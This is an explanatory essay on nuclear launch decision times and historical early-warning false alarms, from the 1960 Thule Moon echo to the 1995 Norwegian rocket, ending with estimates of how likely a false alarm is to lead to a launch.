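The fixed tasks, such as finding the president, take 20 minutes however short the missile's flight is. Cutting the flight time from 30 minutes to 25 therefore halves the time left to decide, from ten minutes to five, and a 20-minute flight leaves none. This is why faster weapons cause more alarm than a difference of a few minutes might suggest.

Better sensors can do little to offset this. Detection already takes only about a minute, so even instant detection would add only about a minute to the window. Chambers and colleagues estimate that perfect detection would add "only additional seconds or minutes", and suggest that the United States could prioritize preventing false alarms.

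Blair estimates that a submarine close to the coast can hit the United States in 15 minutes. The formula then gives 15 − 20, or minus five minutes. Even if the president ordered a launch as soon as the briefing ended at minute 10, the crews would fire their first missile at minute 15, as the warheads landed, and most of the force would still be in its silos.

That sum is for a submarine attack on the silos. An attacker might instead use its submarines against Washington and the command centres, and leave the silos to slower land-based missiles. The president would then need to get the order out before the first warheads hit, but the crews could launch afterwards. Detection, assessment, reaching and briefing the president, and sending the order take 13 minutes in total, so a 15-minute flight leaves two minutes for the decision. A missile fired from 2,000 km away arrives in 11 minutes, which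 leaves no time. In a combined attack, the earliest deadline limits the president's time, even if the silos are safe for another quarter of an hour. Winnefeld expects that getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult if the president died before acting.

Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast to escape detection for their whole flight. In the formula, detection time would then equal flight time.

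Staff can gain time by warning the president before they are sure what they have seen. According to Blair, they have done this. There are more missile launches to track than during the Cold War, and it is harder to tell which ones are a threat, so presidents have received several ambiguous warnings of possible attacks. If the teams spend one minute on assessment instead of three, the president gains two minutes but has weaker evidence.

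### Conflicting estimates

Estimates of how long a president would have to decide vary widely. Around 1970 a naval officer, Commander James Martin, told a group of civilian arms-control advisers that there were "about 20 minutes in there" when a president might decide to launch on warning. That is nearly three times Blair's estimate, and roughly the time left in a 30-minute missile flight if everything except the decision takes ten minutes.

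Sources disagree most about how long the launch crews need. In a study published by the National Security Archive, analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas were surprised to find that a crew needed 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out an order. The air force had lengthened the time from six minutes so that no crew would try to launch before all the others were ready. The analysts added four minutes for decoding messages and transmitting the launch command. Blair, who served in a Minuteman crew in the early 1970s, told the archive that the analysts were mistaken. He said a launch took three minutes at most, and thought that 11 minutes might have been the standard in the late 1960s.

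The eight-minute difference between those figures is longer than the president's entire time in the 2019 timeline. Blair's account is first-hand, but it describes a trained crew carrying out its own procedure. The 11 minutes included a deliberate wait for the slowest crew, so a single crew could have been fast while the force as a whole was slow, at least until the air force changed its rules.

In 1975, Carl Builder and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Altitude matters because a missile that has just left its silo is still close to any warhead exploding there. In Blair's timeline, the first missiles leave five minutes after the decision and the last after ten. If everything after the decision took seven minutes instead of ten, the president's window on a 27-minute flight would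 grow from seven minutes to ten.

Blair's figures vary too. In his 2018 article, he wrote that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. In his timeline a year later, they have only begun to leave by then. Andrew Brown, in a brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, allows two minutes for launching a land-based missile and quotes an estimate that the president would have "at most twelve minutes" to decide. That estimate comes from a 2012 report by Global Zero, the disarmament group that also published Blair's timeline. The difference between twelve minutes and seven matches the time Blair allows for the missiles to leave, although neither source gives this as the reason.

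These estimates are about whether the steps fit into the available time, but a president could receive everything on schedule and still not know what to do. In 1970 a panel reviewing the Defense Department warned that without confirmed nuclear explosions "it is possible that no President could be sure" an attack was in progress. The RAND analysts raised the same problem when they asked how much confidence a launch decision should require and whether it should wait for confirmed explosions on American soil.

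In mid-1981 a Pentagon report examined whether the command system could carry out the launch-under-attack option, which had been in the war plan for nearly two years. It found the prospects poor both in a surprise attack and with American forces on full alert. In the full-alert case, the report assumed that 3.5 minutes would pass between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and the attack on the command systems. It found that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough" to assess the warning, make a decision and send the order in that time, and rated the chance of assured execution as "extremely low".

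By Blair's timeline, the warning teams would not yet have had to state their first level of confidence after 3.5 minutes. The scenario was a severe test, though, because a missile on the path that needs the least launch speed covers only about 220 km in that time, by the simple formula for short flights used earlier. The scenario must have involved a submarine very near its target, or a warhead that did its damage by exploding high above the ground. According to the National Security Archive, the problem was an important reason for the Reagan administration's spending on command and communications. New equipment could help the system survive an attack, but 3.5 minutes would still be too little time for a decision.

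### The Soviet and Russian sequence

Russia has published no comparable timetable, so the order of the steps is clearer than how long each takes. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes a warning network that relies more on computers than the American one. Software assigns the threat level, and a human operator confirms on a separate channel that an automatic warning has gone out. The operator can also argue that the warning is a mistake and should be blocked.

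The designers had planned to give the warning satellites' operators a visual display so that they could judge the evidence themselves, but later dropped it. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written and tested the software, whereas an operator had less training and might be in an emotional state. Relying on the software should shorten the assessment, but it means that the specialists make much of the judgement in advance, without seeing the actual attack.

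According to Dvorkin, a retired major general, Russian leaders decide whether to launch only after ground radars have calculated the missiles' paths. The satellites he describes could show where missiles came from and how many there were, but not where they were going. He expected a newer generation of satellites to do some of the radars' work, with the radars still supplying most of the data.

It is unclear how much time Russia's satellites save. Ryabikhin says they locate a launch about a minute before the radars do. That is hard to believe for a missile fired from the American interior, since Blair says American radars detect Russian missiles at least nine minutes after American satellites do. A one-minute gap is more plausible for a missile launched from a submarine within view of a Russian radar.

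Russia's launch order goes through a computer network called Kazbek. Its portable terminal is the Cheget, or "nuclear briefcase". The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one, and Ryabikhin writes that command posts receive permission to use nuclear weapons only when codes arrive from at least two of the three. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* says instead that the General Staff holds the launch codes and can start an attack with or without the politicians' permission. Both accounts can be true if the briefcases are the authorised route and the General Staff has the technical means to bypass it.

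According to the same page, the Russian system is ready to obtain permission to launch within ten minutes. Soviet missiles then needed two and a half to three minutes to launch, according to notes from a Soviet official's papers that the National Security Archive cites. That figure is for missiles that had already survived a nuclear strike, and it includes a 90-second pause and a 60-second launch cycle. Permission and launch together take about 13 minutes. If Russian radars detect American land-based missiles ten to fifteen minutes after launch, as American radars do with Russian ones, Russia's missiles could leave between minutes 23 and 28 of the American missiles' 30-minute flight. For missiles launched from submarines, the seven to eight minutes of radar warning that Postol estimates would be too short even to obtain permission.

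This helps explain the rule Khromov described, under which Soviet leaders waited for the first nuclear explosions before ordering a launch. Dvorkin, writing about Russia in 2015, says leaders can decide to launch before any warhead lands. The procedure may have changed since Soviet times, or the two men may be describing different options in the same system.

### How a briefing can push a president towards launching

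Blair uses "jamming" to mean pressure on a president to authorise retaliation quickly during a real or apparent attack. This pressure can arise without anyone intending it, because each officer in the chain follows a checklist and everyone on the line expects the president to approve a nuclear response. In some high-threat situations, staff may cut the briefing to 30 seconds and press the president to decide within six minutes.

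The way staff present the choice adds to the pressure. A military aide carries a satchel with the war plans and a one-page graphic of the main options. That page focuses attention on which strike to order, when the harder question is whether to order one at all. The officer who explains the options also recommends one, and the advisers who might object may not have reached a telephone. Meanwhile, the war room follows the conversation and begins to prepare a launch order before the president has decided.

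General Lee Butler, a former commander of US strategic forces, said that US policy assumed the country could absorb the first wave of an attack, but that the military never accepted this in its operations. He said it built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

Some of this preparation is unavoidable because nobody can draft a nuclear war plan in seven minutes. Without prepared options, a president could not use the silo missiles in time. Chambers and colleagues count that as a danger too, since a president might fail to order a strike that would have helped. Winnefeld, who watched many exercises, thinks it highly likely that a president would be uncertain in the vital minutes. He believes officials tend to see only two choices, launching immediately or doing nothing. Waiting then looks like failing to respond, even though the submarines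 can still retaliate later.

Blair disagrees with Chambers and colleagues about how much of this pressure remains. Blair wrote in 2018 that jamming was still the norm in exercises, even though President Obama had told the Pentagon to find ways to increase decision time. A year later, Chambers and colleagues reported that the scripts for emergency conferences had become more conversational and "less interrogative", and that military aides were better prepared to help. Their study lists the 33 current and former officials and other experts they interviewed, including retired heads of Strategic Command, but does not attribute remarks to any of them. The exercises are not public either, so outsiders cannot easily check either claim. A more conversational script may well make it easier for a president to say no, but it does not give the president more time to decide.

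Chambers and colleagues also want senior advisers to practise making nuclear decisions, since most have had little exposure to them. Practice would not have satisfied the Pentagon analysts of 1978, who objected to making a president decide in minutes at all and did not want a crisis to force the choice. The Carter administration's targeting review similarly warned against a "use or lose" choice when other options were available.

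## False alarms and what stopped them

By October 1980, the United States had never convened the emergency conference that would ask a president to respond to a missile attack. Officers had dealt with every false alarm before that stage. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe three levels of conference in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. A missile display conference brought together duty officers at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland to compare their data. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and took first steps to protect the forces. The third level, the missile attack conference, was the only one that included the president.

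### The Moon over Greenland, October 1960

The first well-known false alarm came on 5 October 1960, within days of the Thule radar in Greenland starting work. The radar, the first station of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, indicated a missile attack, but according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), it had picked up echoes from the Moon.

The Moon is about 384,000 km away, so a radar echo from it takes about 2.6 seconds to return. An echo from a missile 4,800 km away, near the limit of the radar's range, takes about 0.03 seconds. The radar had sent dozens more pulses before the Moon's echo came back, and the computer matched the echo to one of those later pulses. The delay therefore seemed to be only a few hundredths of a second, which made the Moon look close enough to be a missile.

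The alarm reached NORAD's headquarters in Colorado. In the account historians usually repeat, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander, asked where Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack that day very unlikely. Officers soon concluded that the report was false, and engineers later changed the equipment to reject echoes from the Moon. Published accounts give few details of how the forces responded.

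In March 1978, Brzezinski told President Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been only seven alarms of this kind since the radar network began operating. Each time, NORAD's commander had assessed his confidence that an attack was under way as "no".

### The exercise data of 9 November 1979

Four threat assessment conferences followed between October 1979 and June 1980. Two of them began after sensors detected real objects. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, two days after the launch-under-attack option entered the war plan, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, the White House military aide. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was a spent rocket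 body about to fall out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call left Odom wondering how to use the "four or five minutes" that remained.

The other case was on the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, when Soviet submarine crews fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980) explained the next day, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that the launches themselves were not unusual. But the warning system estimated that one missile could land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

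On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack, although no real object had triggered the alarm. The National Security Archive's 2020 collection on the false warnings gives the number of missiles as 1,400. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the pattern was what officers would expect from an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The same attack also appeared at several command posts, which made a single faulty display an unlikely explanation.

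The apparent attack came from a test. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained to Carter in a report that Odom forwarded as *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) that someone had inadvertently introduced a simulated attack into NORAD's live warning displays. The system had then automatically sent it to the other command posts, as it was designed to do with a real warning. The press reported that a technician had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because software under test had somehow crossed into the live system. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

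Sources differ on how long the alarm lasted. According to Brown, a threat assessment conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. The headline of the archive's 2020 collection states that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway", apparently omitting the word "no". The alarm did not lead to a missile attack conference.

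During those minutes, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Sources disagree about whether nuclear forces went on alert. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. But Brown told Carter in a top-secret report that nobody activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Because the report was secret and Carter could easily have discovered an alert, Brown had little reason to hide one, although he did want to show that the system had worked. Crews may also have received a warning without a formal change in their alert level.

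SAC and the Pentagon received some satellite and radar data directly as well as through NORAD, and within a minute their officers noticed that the direct data did not match NORAD's. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars showed no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. Brown found the event reassuring overall because people had been able to override the computer's mistake. He banned staff from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned, and in September 1980 NORAD opened a separate site for testing.

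On 14 November Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive, he was most worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. In its reply, the United States dismissed his message as inaccurate. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, objected to the reply's tone and privately thought his own government was complacent about false alerts.

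### The faulty chip, June 1980

On 3 June 1980 the command posts could not agree on what the supposed attack was. Podvig reconstructs the night from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The times below are Eastern and mostly follow his reconstruction, though some documents differ by about a minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later shows 200 |
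| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a missile |
| 2:29 | With SAC's display clear, crews receive orders to shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference |
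| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally answers "no" |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Brown's 7 June report to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), adds that at one point a display showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed.

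The false alarm came from a message that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack report, but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip costing less than fifty cents changed some of the zeros to 2s, so that 0000 could become 2020. Because it did this at random, the command posts received different numbers. The chip was in a multiplexer, a device that packed NORAD's data into messages for the other posts. NORAD's own displays received their data by a different route and never showed any missiles, so its officers could not see what SAC was looking at.

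The same fault had appeared for six seconds on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the backup Pentagon centre's showed 9,000. Nobody opened a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation. After 3 June its staff put the computers back into the same configuration to reproduce the error, which returned on the afternoon of 6 June. A new program meant to catch it failed, and SAC again sent crews to start their engines. NORAD formally rejected the warning within four minutes, but SAC continued its alert for another 13 minutes. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the president's airborne command post, which had taxied into position for take-off on 3 June, did not move on 6 June.

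Podvig notes that stray 2s from the chip could not have produced the 9,000 missiles shown on 28 May or the six that appeared at the Pentagon on 6 June. Brown told a surprised Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. Engineers at Ford Aerospace nevertheless concluded that it had caused the June alarms.

Air force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's staff that officers disbelieved the displays on 3 June because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different data. The senators concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machine's mistake. They also defended SAC's decision to start the engines, since bombers have only minutes to escape and crews can always shut the engines down.

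Podvig is less impressed, because he sees no good reason for the duty officer to upgrade the conference 24 minutes into the alarm if everyone knew within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater say the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but Podvig thinks this explanation is too generous. The upgrade also caused the Pacific command post aircraft to take off. Podvig finds SAC's behaviour on 6 June even harder to defend, because by then everyone knew that the system was producing false messages. He thinks operators were following checklists that gave them no way to record that they did not trust the display.

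Podvig's criticism is fair, but it concerns unnecessary alerts, which fall well short of a launch. The senators worried about the opposite mistake and asked whether staff distracted by stray data could have dealt with a real attack that came right after it. Brown also feared that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

The repairs gave officers more ways to check what they saw. NORAD installed a display of the data it was sending out and removed the missile count from the test message. Permanently open telephone lines let the command posts compare displays immediately. SAC's duty officer previously had to alert the crews at any indication of attack, but under most conditions he now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first.

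### Which night the telephone rang

The best-known story from these months appears in the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later headed the CIA. Gates heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so he waited for confirmation. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

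Gates blames exercise tapes for the false alarm, which points to 9 November 1979 as the date of the call. The National Security Archive used the same date in 2012. Two nearly identical essays published in late 2019 give different dates. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) puts the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), published by the Arms Control Association, puts it on 3 June 1980.

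The June date fits Gates's story better. Chronologies usually place the November alarm during morning working hours, whereas the June one began at about 2:25 a.m. In the National Security Archive's 2020 collection, Odom writes of the 3 June conference call, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". The numbers in Gates's story, 250 and then 2,200, are also closer to the 200 and then 2,020 missiles on SAC's display that night than to the 1,400 reported in November. Three calls with pauses between them would also fit more easily into June's half-hour alarm than into November's, which officers settled in six or eight minutes.

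Most likely, Odom rang Brzezinski on 3 June and the exercise tape came into the story from the previous November, but the evidence does not prove this. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski briefed Carter on the June alarm soon afterwards and did not mention being woken. Gates wrote his account years later and at second hand, and he or Brzezinski may have merged two or three events, including Odom's own call at four in the morning in October.

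If so, Brzezinski came within a minute of waking the president over data that the duty officers had already dismissed. NORAD had told SAC by 2:28 that no sensor had detected a missile. Odom apparently passed on the numbers faster than the officers' doubts about them.

### The Oko satellites, 26 September 1983

Computer errors caused the American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, while the sensors worked correctly. In the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, the sensors themselves falsely detected an attack.

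Relations between the superpowers were very poor. The United States was openly preparing to deploy Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe in response to the Soviet SS-20 (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Some of these missiles could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. On 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet intelligence officers abroad had orders to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

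Shortly after midnight on 26 September, an alarm sounded at Serpukhov-15, the bunker south of Moscow that controlled the new Oko ("eye") warning satellites. The computers indicated that the United States had launched one ICBM, then four more. The duty officer was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, an engineer.

The satellites had mistaken sunlight for rocket engines. They flew on elongated Molniya orbits, which carried them about 40,000 km above the northern hemisphere and kept each of them there for hours. They viewed the American missile fields from the side, across the edge of the Earth. From that angle, a rising missile's plume would appear against black space, where it would be easier to pick out than against the bright land, sea and cloud seen from directly above.

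But a satellite looking along the edge of the Earth also sees the tops of distant clouds from a very low angle, and sunlight that strikes a cloud layer at a shallow angle can reflect strongly in the same general direction. It was afternoon over the missile fields, a few days after the autumn equinox, and for a short time the Sun, some high clouds and a satellite lined up so that this glare reached the sensor. The bright spots appeared near where missile plumes would have been, and the software classified them as launches.

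By Petrov's account, the word "launch" lit up on a large screen, and the computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) describes the word as an automatic order to prepare for retaliation. That seems to overstate the authority of a satellite control bunker, whose job was to report what the satellites detected.

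In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for his doubts. He had learned in training that an American first strike would be massive, so five missiles made little sense. The system was new, and he did not fully trust it. He thought the signal had passed through some thirty levels of verification too quickly. He also believed his civilian training had helped. His colleagues were all professional soldiers, he said, and would have reported an attack if they had been on duty.

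The fourth reason for doubt, often given as part of his decision, was that ground radar showed nothing. Physics Today notes that the radar was more reliable but would have detected incoming missiles only minutes later. It would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either, so Petrov first had to make a judgement on the satellite data alone. He had better grounds for that judgement as more time passed without a radar detection. By his own account, he knew he was right only after 23 minutes, when nothing had landed. He said in 2013 that he had never been sure during the alarm.

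Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles was sensible, but it would not always have worked. An attacker might fire a few missiles first to destroy the enemy's leadership or blind its radars. The same test would have failed in November 1979, when the display showed over a thousand missiles, as an American officer would expect in a real attack. It probably served Petrov well because he combined it with what he knew about his equipment.

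Petrov then telephoned his superiors and insisted that the alarm was false. This took some courage, because the system's designers had preferred software to an operator's judgement. Some accounts say he simply withheld the warning, but the system was not built to let him do that. Podvig, who sees no reason to doubt Petrov's own story, explains that the computer automatically sent an alarm to higher command once it had classified a signal as a launch, especially if there was more than one.

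Whether he prevented a nuclear war depends on what those superiors would have done. Blair thought it was the closest his country had come to accidental nuclear war. He described the Soviet system as then primed to expect an attack and retaliate quickly, and believed its leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of KGB counter-intelligence abroad, thought the leadership might have tried to strike first because it expected an American attack.

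Podvig doubts that Petrov's decision alone prevented a launch. At least three higher command centres, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, would have assessed the alarm. He is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. Even if none had, he argues, the leadership would have issued only the preliminary command and waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations similarly said that neither country could even consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of data from a single system.

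Podvig's argument about the chain of command is stronger than his argument about what its members would have decided. Petrov could not launch anything, and nobody seriously disputes that others would have had to act. The claim that they would have waited for explosions rests largely on Khromov's word. The Russian mission's statement is weaker evidence, since it came from a government with good reason to present its controls as sound. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack. A preliminary command would also have carried a risk, because if American intelligence had noticed Soviet forces suddenly preparing to fire, Washington might have raised its own alert in a month when neither side trusted the other.

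The Soviet Union later added a check from a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator and views the missile fields from another direction. A cloud that reflects sunlight into one satellite's sensor is unlikely to reflect it into the other's at the same moment. This was a good remedy for glare, but it did not provide dual phenomenology, which is confirmation by two types of sensor that rely on different physical effects.

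The defence minister reportedly had a stern talk with the system's chief designer. Petrov's superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the duty log. He thought they never rewarded him because doing so would have meant punishing the influential scientists who had built the system. The public learned of the alarm only in the 1990s, from General Yuri Votintsev, who had received Petrov's report. One semi-official Russian history dates the alarm to July 1983, probably by mistake. The Soviet Union apparently also had an accident with a training tape in the 1970s, but little is known about it.

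### The Norwegian research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the aurora. Russian early-warning radar detected the rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII. It was larger than earlier research rockets from the site, and on radar it resembled a Trident missile launched from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. A single missile could not have disarmed Russia, but its warhead might have blinded the radars by exploding at high altitude before a larger attack. Petrov's argument that a real attack would begin with many missiles would therefore have been of little use.

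The radar and its computers worked correctly. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

The warning reached a higher level of command than any of the others. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and by most accounts he consulted his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Within about eight minutes, by the usual estimate, officers had tracked the rocket long enough to see that it was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Russia fired nothing, but accounts differ on how far its forces raised their readiness.

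Specialists also disagree about how serious the alarm was. Some treat it as the only known time a leader prepared to decide on a nuclear response to an apparent attack. Sceptics suspect that Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, dramatised a procedure that had worked as intended. In either case, relations with Washington were far better than in 1983, and Russian leaders had no obvious reason to expect an attack.

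### Sensors, time and permission to disagree

A second source of information helped in most of these cases, but it was not always available when officers needed it. In 1979 and 1980, American officers could compare the information from NORAD with direct sensor data within a minute. Petrov had nothing to compare the warning with in the first minutes. In 1995 the radar was tracking a real rocket, so officers had to watch where it went, which takes longer than comparing two displays. In an attack from a nearby submarine, there may not be enough time to do that.

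The formal process was slow even when doubts arose quickly. On 3 June 1980, 29 minutes passed between the first false display and NORAD's formal "no", roughly the flight time of an ICBM from Russia. In November 1979 the assessment took six to eight minutes, whereas Blair's timeline of an attack allows three. By the eighth minute of that timeline, staff are already trying to reach the president. The officers on duty were confident without the formal answer that the displays were wrong, but a president who heard only that the assessment was incomplete would have had much less information to judge by.

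People also needed permission to act on their doubts. SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack, and did so even on 6 June, when the fault was already known. Petrov had less information, and his warning system reported an attack with greater certainty, yet he told his superiors that the alarm was false. Podvig concludes from the American alarms that keeping a person in the loop guarantees little by itself, because that person follows procedures that assume an attack could come at any minute.

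The political situation made some alarms easier to dismiss. Khrushchev's visit to New York was a reason to doubt the Thule report, and better relations between Moscow and Washington probably helped in 1995. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the American alarms, argued that officers might have been more inclined to believe them during a confrontation with Moscow, or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Soviet training launches that led to a threat assessment conference took place less than twelve weeks before the faulty chip set off the alarm of 3 June.

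## How likely a false alarm is to lead to a launch

In 1969 opponents of missile defence, among them Senator Albert Gore Sr., suggested launching missiles on warning instead, so that they would not be destroyed in their silos. The White House wanted to dismiss the idea as "dangerous and irresponsible", so Lawrence Lynn, a defence analyst on its staff, gathered figures on false reports for Henry Kissinger. According to the National Security Archive, Lynn found that half of the initial reports from over-the-horizon radar, which bounces its signals off the upper atmosphere, were false. He expected the new infrared satellites to be far more reliable, with perhaps one false alarm a year.

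*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant (Marsh, 1985), contains later counts from NORAD itself of how often the command posts held a conference about a missile report.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
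| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

The number of conferences on a possible threat rose sixfold in six years. Marsh attributes the rise to sensors that were more sensitive but still needed calibrating, to more Soviet missile tests, and to new criteria from the Joint Chiefs for calling a conference. The count therefore depends on Soviet activity and American procedure as well as on errors.

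Estimates of the false-alarm rate depend heavily on which conferences an analyst counts. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, who modelled launch on warning in 1984, treated every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, which gives about 143 a year. Marsh objected that NORAD defined the term more narrowly, and counted only the six threat assessment conferences, or about one a year. She also wrote that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases. That cannot be right for two of them, because sensors had detected a falling rocket body in October 1979 and real Soviet missiles in March 1980. So at most four of the six came from faulty equipment or human mistakes.

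### When two sensors fail together

NORAD's counts of false alarms contradict the claim by analysts at McDonnell Douglas, the aerospace contractor, that the chance of a false alarm from any one warning system is "negligible". The analysts also called the chance of matching false alarms from two systems that measure different things "infinitesimal", which is correct only if the two systems fail independently.

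Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each produce one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. The two overlap if the radar alarm starts within ten minutes of the satellite alarm's start, before or after. That is a 20-minute window in a year of 525,600 minutes, so the alarms would overlap about once every 26,000 years.

Marsh used a similar method. She assumed one false alarm a year from all sensors combined and calculated how often a second would follow within 27 minutes, leaving at least three minutes to launch before a missile on a 30-minute flight landed. The result was once in 19,467 years. For a submarine attack, where the second alarm would have to follow within nine minutes, it was once in 58,400 years. If the president acted on a single kind of sensor, the interval could be as short as one year. She stressed that this was a lower bound, since the alarm would also have to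 last long enough to convince the president.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the satellite system's false alarms have a cause that also affects the radars. Both systems would then report a false attack at the same time about once a century, which is about 260 times more often than if their false alarms were independent. Nearly all of these joint false alarms would come from the shared causes, so making either sensor more reliable in other ways would hardly reduce the risk.

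One per cent may be too low, because a single cause can make satellites and radars both appear to show an attack. Two of the six threat assessment conferences, those of November 1979 and June 1980, began with faults in computers that handled data from both kinds of sensor. A harmless rocket could also mislead. A satellite would correctly detect its plume and a radar would correctly track it, so their agreement would show only that a rocket had been launched.

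The other side's reaction can also make a false alarm look real. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes a sequence in which one country raises its readiness while it checks a false alarm, the other country notices and responds, and the first takes the response as confirmation. That response isn't independent evidence of an attack, because the false alarm led to it.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* finds that China has both kinds of sensor but probably has no safeguard requiring them to agree. It also reports that Chinese experts are interested in fusing data from different sensors and hope that artificial intelligence will tell real alarms from false ones. If software merges the data before an officer sees them, the officer can no longer check one sensor against the other.

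### How expectations change the meaning of an alarm

Even an alarm that both kinds of sensor confirm does not reveal by itself how likely an attack is. That also depends on how often real attacks happen, and Bayes' rule combines the two. If real attacks come at a rate of r a year, if every one sets off a confirmed alarm, and if false confirmed alarms come at a rate of f a year, then:

probability that the attack is real = r / (r + f)

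In the example above, a false alarm occurs once a century, so f is 0.01. In calm times, leaders might expect a real attack once in a thousand years, which makes r 0.001. A confirmed alarm is then genuine about 9 per cent of the time. In a severe crisis they might put r at 0.1, and an alarm based on the same sensor readings would be genuine about 91 per cent of the time.

If the sensors were independent, as the contractor assumed, f would be 0.00004 and a confirmed alarm in calm times would be 96 per cent likely to be real. An officer who believed this could therefore be almost certain of an attack when the true probability was 9 per cent.

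Leaders can also misjudge r. A government that wrongly thinks its enemy is about to strike will treat an alarm as 91 per cent reliable even though ten out of eleven such alarms are false. Soviet leaders were at risk of this mistake in 1983, when their intelligence officers had orders to look for signs of a surprise attack. Even if leaders in a crisis judge r correctly, one confirmed alarm in eleven is false.

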